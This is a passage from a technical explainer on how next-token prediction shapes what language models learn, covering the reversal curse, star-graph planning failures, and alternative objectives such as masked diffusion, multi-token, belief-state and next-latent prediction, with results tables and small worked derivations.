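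Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. That step does not reward adding information about A to the model's representation of B.

Jeon and colleagues make this exact for a very small model, following a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and others. Let w(x→y) be a weight that measures how strongly the token x favours y as a prediction. If a text consists only of A followed by B, then

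P(B | A) = exp w(A→B) / Σ_y exp w(A→y)

Training on this text has the following effects:

1. The model reads A and predicts the next token. Its loss is −ln P(B | A).
2. A training step of size η raises w(A→B) by η(1 − P(B | A)). It lowers the weight from A to every other token y by ηP(y | A).
3. The model hadn't read B when it made the prediction, so the loss doesn't depend on any weight from B. Those weights stay exactly as they were.
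4. With enough steps, P(B | A) approaches 1. If all the weights started at zero and there are 1,000 possible tokens, P(A | B) is still 1/1,000.

In a longer text, the model also learns what follows B, but that is usually a full stop or the rest of the sentence, not A.

A real model uses the same parameters for many tokens, so a change to one link can affect others. The GPT-3 experiments suggest that this sharing does little for the reverse link. Berglund and colleagues also cite Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training examples affected the predictions of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model predicted B from A, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A.

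The next-token loss somewhat favours models that avoid the reversal curse, because in ordinary text a statement in one order makes the reversed statement more likely to appear elsewhere. A model that learned this pattern would predict new text better, but ordinary training rarely produces this generalisation.

### Repairing the link with sentences that seem to say nothing

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the reverse link without seeing the reversed fact. Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer that receives a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and has to output "Bob". The person and the relation contribute equally to each possible answer's score.

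The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. Many different sets of weights give a positive margin on every training example, so the question is which set training will choose. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient descent tends towards weights with the smallest nuclear norm among those that keep every margin at 1 or more, apart from their overall scale. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is

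√(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|)

According to the zero-margin theorem, the transformer gives Bob's wife exactly the same score as every other wife if training includes only forward facts. A second theorem establishes that Bob's wife scores higher than the others if training also includes examples that map each person to themselves, which the researchers call an identity bridge.

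A simplified table for one couple, which leaves out the relation, shows why. Rows are inputs, columns are outputs, and q is the reverse link from Bob to Alice. With only the forward fact, the table is:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | q | 0 |

The squared entries add up to 1 + q² and the determinant is −q, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |q|. The norm is smallest when q is 0, which means there is no reverse link.

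The identity examples require a link from Alice to Alice and another from Bob to Bob:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | q | 1 |

The nuclear norm is now √(3 + q² + 2|1 − q|), which falls from √5, or about 2.24, when q is 0 to its minimum of 2 when q is 1. The preference for a small norm therefore creates a reverse link that no example contained. The relation then determines whether the answer should be a wife or a husband.

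The theorem assumes that the representation of "wife" is the exact opposite of the representation of "husband", and therefore that the model has learned that the two relations are inverses. This assumption seems reasonable, since Zhu and colleagues' transformers learned such connections from text.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. When trained only on forward facts, the model never answered a reverse question correctly. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, and led the model to answer in about 60% of cases that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy on reverse questions rose to about 50% when the training data combined a roundabout version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact.

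The roundabout sentence doesn't identify Alice's husband, but it is more helpful than "Alice is Alice". Alice is now the answer to a question about a wife, with "Alice's husband" in the position "Bob" will have in the test question. The model then only has to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike.

This is still a fragile remedy. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token but only 10% for names of three. It also fell from 55% to 12% when weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, was half its best value. But the experiment shows that a next-token predictor can answer reverse questions even if its training data doesn't include the reversed facts.

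Other explanations of the curse may be compatible with this one. Ma and colleagues cite *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), which attributes it to a bias in how models recall facts, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), which attributes it to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. The second paper also reports that memory layers designed to keep concepts separate improved reversal further. Its explanation would fit the poor results for long names if it is harder for a model to treat several tokens as one person.

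### Predicting hidden words

A masked diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from all the visible tokens on both sides. It generates text by gradually filling in hidden tokens. The reversal curse is much weaker in these models.

Suppose the training text is "A is B", and a question mark stands for a hidden token. One training example will be "? is B", which teaches the model to predict A from B, something next-token training on this text doesn't do. But Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why training with hidden tokens succeeds, because the reverse question is "B is ?", where B comes before the hidden token instead of after it.

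Their explanation separates what the model stores from how it retrieves it. In most current transformers, a token's position affects how much attention other tokens pay to it, but not the content that it passes on. In a one-layer model,

contribution of B to the score of A = attention to B × w(B→A)

The weight w(B→A) is the same whether B comes before or after the gap. Training on "? is B" raises this weight, so it also helps with "B is ?", provided the model attends strongly enough to B in the second order. The researchers prove that attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated, but their proof relies on statistical assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for practical models.

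A more direct test changed only how a one-layer model represented positions, and the results differed as the theory predicts. The training sequences had ten tokens and always put A before B. When each token's content included its position, the model answered 11.5% of reverse questions correctly. With RoPE, the usual method in current models, it answered 43.1% correctly. With ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance, it answered 99.8% correctly. A next-token model answered none correctly.

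The researchers also fine-tuned larger models on one order of a set of general facts and tested them on both.

| Model | Training method | Accuracy, trained order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream, 7 billion | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Next token | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | Next token | 89.8% | 2.3% |
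| Qwen-3.5, 4 billion | Next token | 100% | 0% |

Dream started out as a next-token model, which may explain why it did worse than LLaDA. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) similarly found that GLM, a model that learned to fill in blanks, got about 80% of reversed facts right, while Llama got none. Fine-tuning Llama with a method that let it use context in both directions raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

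### Reversing or rewriting the text

Developers can also keep next-token prediction and change the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. They kept names and similar phrases intact, so a reversed sentence might read "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model then has to predict Daphne Barrington's name from the film's title.

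Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same text, though they trained on twice as many tokens in that comparison. Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet will state many of them in only one order.

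The alternative is to rewrite facts as normal sentences in the opposite order. This worked for the jobs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Models that saw facts about invented celebrities in 30 wordings still couldn't reverse them, so varying the wording isn't enough. A person or another model has to find each fact and state its inverse correctly. Reversing the words requires no understanding of the text, but it makes half of the training data unnatural language.

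A language model could do much of the rewriting itself, since models can almost perfectly reverse a statement given in the prompt. The model would then train on the sentences it had written.

### One stored fact or two?

A model that can answer in both directions might have stored a single fact that it can reach from either side, or it might have stored each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence in two kinds of models that had learned to fill in hidden words. One kind used context on both sides, as masked diffusion models do. The other was a next-token model that read each sentence with some words hidden, then predicted the complete sentence.

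In each dataset, the training text gave many facts in both orders, but the test facts only as "A, relation, B". The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the source of the fact.

| Dataset | Context on both sides | Next token with a masked copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
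| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models in the last column still saw A and B together and had to fill in other hidden words, but they got no practice at predicting A from the rest of the sentence. Reversal therefore depends on what the model has to predict, as well as on whether it can see context on both sides. Practice at predicting A wasn't always enough. On the artificial symbols, the models with context on both sides succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid B as well.

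The identity bridge also trains the model to predict the source, because the answer to "The wife of Alice's husband" is Alice. But the model never had to predict Alice from Bob's name, so training doesn't always have to include the exact prediction the test requires.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they answered a forward question and its reverse, and found them far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two separate facts. For the next-token models, this held even when the separate facts were completely unrelated, while for the others it held mainly when they were about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models probably stored two entries for each fact.

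The activations are rather weak evidence for this. A model about to answer "Daphne Barrington" should be in a different state from one about to answer with a film title, even if both answers come from the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that a nonlinear relation could connect the two directions.

But other evidence also makes it seem more likely that a model stores a fact as two entries, one for each direction, than as one. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments by Kevin Meng and others, who edited facts inside language models and found that the edits didn't work in both directions. In the one-layer theory, w(A→B) and w(B→A) are also separate numbers. Jeon and colleagues use "shared storage" to mean that both word orders use the same link from B to A, not that one link serves both directions of the fact. The evidence from large models is still thin, though.

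### Does a model know a fact that it can recall from only one side?

Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it answers four questions about it, two direct and two reverse, correctly more than half the time. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not know between 26% and 34% of the facts without reasoning, although they could complete 95% to 98% of them in the original passage. With reasoning, they still did not know 11% to 12%.

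That standard is useful for measuring reliability, but it seems too strict as a definition of knowledge. The transformers trained on invented families used "A is the father of B" to answer a new question about A's son. They could apply the fact beyond the sentence they had learned, which is the second of the three graded tests. But they often failed when a question started from B. It seems more accurate to say that such a model knows something about A that it doesn't know about B. So a right answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model will recall the fact whenever it is relevant.

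Human memory also depends on direction. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people had more trouble recalling material in reverse. In a 1995 study by Shu Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two use different processes.

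But recalling a list backwards is a different task from reversing a fact. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as GPT-3's complete failure with the invented celebrities.

For some facts, the direction that is easier for people may be the harder one for a model. Many people recognise names that they couldn't recall, so someone who has once read about Mary Lee Pfeiffer may find it easier to name her son than to name Tom Cruise's mother. GPT-4 did better on the question about the mother. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' success on multiple-choice questions to this human ability to recognise an answer without being able to recall it. The behaviour is similar, but that doesn't show that the causes are the same.

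## Do objectives that look further ahead or in both directions learn more?

A model trained to predict the next token can fail to learn to make a choice whose consequences appear only later, even if every training example shows the right choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Other researchers have since used the task to test objectives that train a model to predict more than the next token.

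### Finding a path through a star graph

A star graph has a start at its centre and several separate paths leading out from it:

```
      3 → 8 → 1
    ↗
  7 → 5 → 2 → 9
    ↘
      4 → 6 → 0
```

The model receives all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. If the goal is 9, it has to write 7, 5, 2, 9. Every graph has new random numbers, so the model has to learn a method.

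In ordinary training, the model is given the correct numbers up to each point, even if it would have predicted others. After 7 and 5, it can find the connection that begins with 5 and copy the 2, then find the 9 the same way. It needs the goal only for the first step, where 7 leads to 3, 5 and 4. A model that gives these three equal probability has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on that step and zero on the later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

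Writing the path backward removes the difficulty. Only one connection leads into each number, so the model can look up what comes before 9, then before 2, then before 5.

The table gives the share of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved after training on 200,000 examples. Path lengths include the start.

| Graph | Next token, forward | Next token, backward | Whole path at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
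| 2 paths of 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 paths of 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

The forward model did about as well as picking a path at random. When the researchers chose a random first step for it, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. The one exception was the graph with 20 paths.

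For the last column, the model had to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct steps, so it couldn't use the shortcut. This worked on some graphs, but smaller models solved only the simplest one or none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls the method inconsistent, but treats its successes as further evidence that seeing the correct steps causes the problem.

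### Why the first step is so hard to learn

A model that has learned the shortcut can still lower its loss by getting the first step right, but to do so it has to trace the path from 9 to 2 to 5 internally. If it gets any link wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so learning part of the method doesn't reduce the loss.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that this is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. If two paths run side by side and swap places at every 1 in the string, then whether the goal lies on the path that started on the left depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. Gradient descent, which trains a model through small adjustments, is known to be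 bad at learning parity for long strings.

The first step is also hard to learn by itself. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the model to predict only that step, it was right 50.2% of the time with two paths and 18.9% with five. The model could have learned how to trace a path from the later steps, but the shortcut lets it predict them without learning this.

On star graphs, the model goes wrong at the first step, which it has not learned to predict well. Given the right first step, a small model nearly always completed paths of up to 40 numbers. This differs from the older complaint that errors accumulate as a model writes, which assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. Under that argument, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

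Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a program that checks for errors and backtracks could fix accumulated errors, but couldn't help a model that never learned the right choice. That seems too strong for star graphs, where the program could try each path in turn. But if a task requires many such choices, there are soon too many combinations to try. A model could also avoid the problem by writing out the path backward before answering, if it had been trained to.

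### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a model has to predict the next k tokens from the same context. If P₁ is its prediction for the next token, P₂ for the one after, and so on, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) × [ln P₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + ln Pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict more than one token ahead, but had them generate one token at a time. On star graphs with two paths of length five, training to predict two tokens raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used.

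They also tested binary trees, in which every step before the last is a choice between two branches, so the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token models did learn this task, but multi-token models usually did better, especially when they were small or had little data. Multi-token prediction therefore has benefits beyond avoiding the shortcut.

The gains varied a lot between tasks. In 3-SAT, a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven tokens.

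Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a two-layer transformer and paths of three numbers. The token two steps after the start is the goal, which is already in the prompt. The extra prediction comes directly from the first layer, so that layer learns to find the goal. The second layer can then look up which number leads to it. In next-token training, neither layer's part helps without the other's, so both are much harder to discover. The researchers found a similar attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer.

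Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it less accurate about which steps can come next. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* illustrates this with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A simple linear model trained to predict two steps also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in its data. Both C and D lead to E, so training on one route affected the other.

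The proposed remedy is to train each long-range prediction to match the model's internal state after it has read the tokens in between. The table shows the results for models trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues introduced the compression and distinction scores. The last column gives the share of valid routes when each turn had a 1% chance of being a random detour.

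| Training | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, matching internal states | 0.143 | 0.285 | 73.3% |

The uncertainty in each score is between 0.01 and 0.02, so eight-token prediction alone made no clear difference to compression. Matching the internal states helped a little, but both eight-token models were worse than the next-token model at telling different states apart.

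### Reading from both ends

Even a perfect multi-token predictor can miss how the tokens it predicts are related. Hu and colleagues give the example of a language with four equally likely texts: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. D means that the next two letters are the same, and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each letter separately can therefore represent D and S identically at that point and still have the lowest possible loss. A transformer can look back at the first letter later, but its current state doesn't contain everything needed to predict the rest.

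The Belief State Transformer has to keep this information. One network, F, summarises the beginning of a text, and another, B, summarises an ending. Between them is a gap. From the two summaries, the model predicts the first and last tokens of the gap:

loss = −ln P(first token of gap | F, B) − ln P(last token of gap | F, B)

It trains on many pairs of beginnings and endings from each text, and some of the endings are empty. Hu and colleagues prove that if its predictions are perfect, F contains everything in the beginning that matters for the rest of the text:

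1. Start with an empty ending. The model can then predict the last token of the text from F.
2. Add that token to the ending. The model can now predict the token before it from F and the new ending.
3. Continue until the gap is full. By the chain rule, this gives the right probability for every possible continuation.
4. The model had no information about the beginning except F, so F must contain everything relevant.

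In the four-text language, if the final letter is A, the middle letter is A after D and B after S, so F has to distinguish D from S.

With 8 million training graphs, the Belief State Transformer solved star graphs with two paths of length 5, five paths of length 5 and two paths of length 20. It generated these paths forward, with an empty ending. Removing either the backward network or the prediction of the last token in the gap reduced accuracy to random guessing. In a harder test in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, with only 200,000 graphs and a wider range of numbers, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on seven paths of length 7.

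The method takes a lot of compute because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the text's length. On short children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times as slowly as an ordinary model and had a higher next-token loss, 1.013 compared with 0.929. A later version used only 2% of the pairs and put more weight on ordinary next-token prediction. It trained about four times as slowly as the ordinary model and matched its loss, at 0.926, but became worse at predicting backward.

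### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction adds a small network, g, that predicts the transformer's next internal state, hₜ₊₁, from its current state, hₜ, and the next token:

loss = −ln P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ × distance between hₜ₊₁ and g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The full objective also compares the token probabilities computed from the real and predicted states.

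If both terms are as low as possible, the current state is enough to predict the whole future. The model can get the next token's probabilities from hₜ, choose a token, use g to compute the next state, and repeat. The two terms match the two conditions in Shalizi and Shalizi's result about summaries of the past. Ordinary next-token training enforces only the first condition.

The next-latent model solved nearly all star graphs of three kinds, including the kind with seven paths of length 7, which the Belief State Transformer failed to solve. It also did best on a version of Countdown. The horizon is the number of steps that the extra training objective covers.

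| Training | Accuracy, horizon of 1 | Accuracy, horizon of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 57.3% |
| Next latent | 54.8% | 58.7% |

Next-token training reached 33.1% and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%.

On random taxi routes, next-latent training raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. When three quarters of the turns were random detours, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%, though multi-token training did equally well on this measure. These models trained for six passes through the data, while Vafa and colleagues' next-token model trained for one and scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with detours. Longer training may therefore have improved the compression score more than the new objective did.

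### When a low latent loss is misleading

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that a model can predict its own states perfectly without predicting text well, and the reverse. The analysis separates three kinds of error:

- the loss on the next token
- the error in predicting the next state from the true current state
- the error after the model has run freely for several steps, using each predicted state to predict the next one

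A low latent loss doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything about the text. If a model's internal state is the same whatever it reads, it can predict its next state perfectly, so the second and third errors are zero. But it can predict tokens only from their overall frequencies. For the even process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length, its next-token loss would be 0.918 bits per symbol instead of the ideal 0.667. Next-latent training guards against collapse to a constant state by keeping the next-token loss.

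Hong's other example is a perfect token predictor whose state has an extra part that doesn't affect the output. This part changes by a random amount at each step. The best guess is that it will stay the same, and the average squared error of that guess is eight times as large after eight steps as after one. This error doesn't affect the next-token loss.

The drift can be smaller. If each state is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, and the average squared error is 1 after one step, it grows to 4.29 after eight free steps. It eventually levels off at about 5.26 because the influence of old noise fades.

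This matters for models that do some of their reasoning by passing internal states forward without writing tokens. It is less of a problem for next-latent prediction as described above, because the network g receives each token and could in principle predict the next state exactly, though small errors could still build up. In Hong's analysis, the model predicts its next state without receiving the next token, so some error is unavoidable. In Hong's example, the drift changes the text only if a later calculation uses the part of the state that doesn't directly affect the output.

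One experiment suggests that g can remain accurate over many steps. The task was to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, g was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens, using the transformer only for the first state. The transformer, which had only two layers, failed on the longer sequences.

### Predicting tokens in any order

For masked diffusion models, which recall reversed facts better than next-token models do, the loss is an average of

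−ln P(hidden token | all visible tokens)

over every possible choice of which tokens to hide. For a text of L tokens, next-token training involves L different predictions, but this objective involves L × 2ᴸ⁻¹. Ten tokens give 5,120 predictions instead of 10.

Some of these predictions may be infeasible even for simple data. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) considers texts that begin with random tokens and continue with facts calculated from them. Suppose the first tokens give each of many objects one of five colours, and the later ones state whether certain pairs of objects differ in colour. If the colours are visible, it is easy to work out whether a pair differs. If the colours are hidden and each object appears in roughly 13 to 16 known pairs, the pairs still contain information about the colours, but a conjecture from statistical physics implies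 that no efficient program can recover it. Unlike the examples based on one-way functions, this one doesn't use a function designed to be hard to invert.

The order of prediction made only a small difference on ordinary text. One masked model had a loss of 3.171 when it predicted tokens from left to right, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in a random order.

Any-order training has a clear advantage when the best order varies from case to case. In Sudoku, some empty cells are much easier to fill than others. Kim and colleagues compared filling the cells in random order with starting with the cell where the model's first choice was furthest ahead of its second.

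| Model | Sudoku | Zebra logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, random order | 6.9% | 76.9% |
| Masked, clearest choice first | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| Next token | 9.7% | 80.3% |
| Next token, with a good order in the training data | 87.2% | 91.2% |

Both masked results for each puzzle come from the same trained model, so the improvement is due entirely to the order in which it filled in the answer. The masked model solved 49.9% of Sudokus harder than any in training, compared with 32.6% for the next-token model that had learned a good order.

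### New information, easier training or a better representation?

These objectives can teach a model more from the same data by making it predict different things, as with the chess games that began with the final board. An ideal next-token predictor would have zero loss on every star graph, so the gains there must come from training that gets closer to the ideal.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, provides further evidence that the gains don't come from new information. Suppose a model gives "late" a probability of 0.5 as the second word of the innkeeper's note before reading any of the note. After reading "Return", it gives "late" a probability of 0.75. The training signal for the early prediction has two parts:

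actual result − early prediction = (later prediction − early prediction) + (actual result − later prediction)

If the word is "late", the actual result is 1 and the two parts are 0.25 and 0.25. If the word is "early", the result is 0 and the parts are 0.25 and −0.75. The first part moves the earlier prediction toward the later, better-informed one. The second part averages zero if the later prediction is right, so it is mostly noise.

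Teoh removed the second part of the signal that the multi-token loss sends to the main network. Compared with standard multi-token training, this lowered the next-token loss and raised accuracy on standard tasks at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The useful part of the signal therefore comes from the model's own next-token predictions, which it learned from the same text.

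It is harder to tell how much a better-structured representation contributes, because changing the objective affects both the representation and how easily the model learns. The best evidence is that next-latent training did far better than multi-token training on Countdown when both covered only one extra step. On children's stories, the next-latent model's internal states also contained more information about tokens up to 20 steps ahead.

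The benefits on ordinary text have been much smaller. The next-latent experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested on multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Next-token loss (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 2.35 | 58.8% |
| Multi-token, horizon of 2 | 2.40 | 58.7% |
| Next latent, horizon of 2 | 2.39 | 59.2% |

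Differences of less than half a percentage point are weak evidence of better knowledge, and both new objectives slightly raised the next-token loss. Even so, Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models that use multi-token prediction. One reason is speed, because a model can draft several tokens with little compute and then check them all at once.

Models trained with these objectives also can't learn facts that the data doesn't determine, such as whether the lamp outside the inn attracts the guests or the innkeeper lights it because of the guests.
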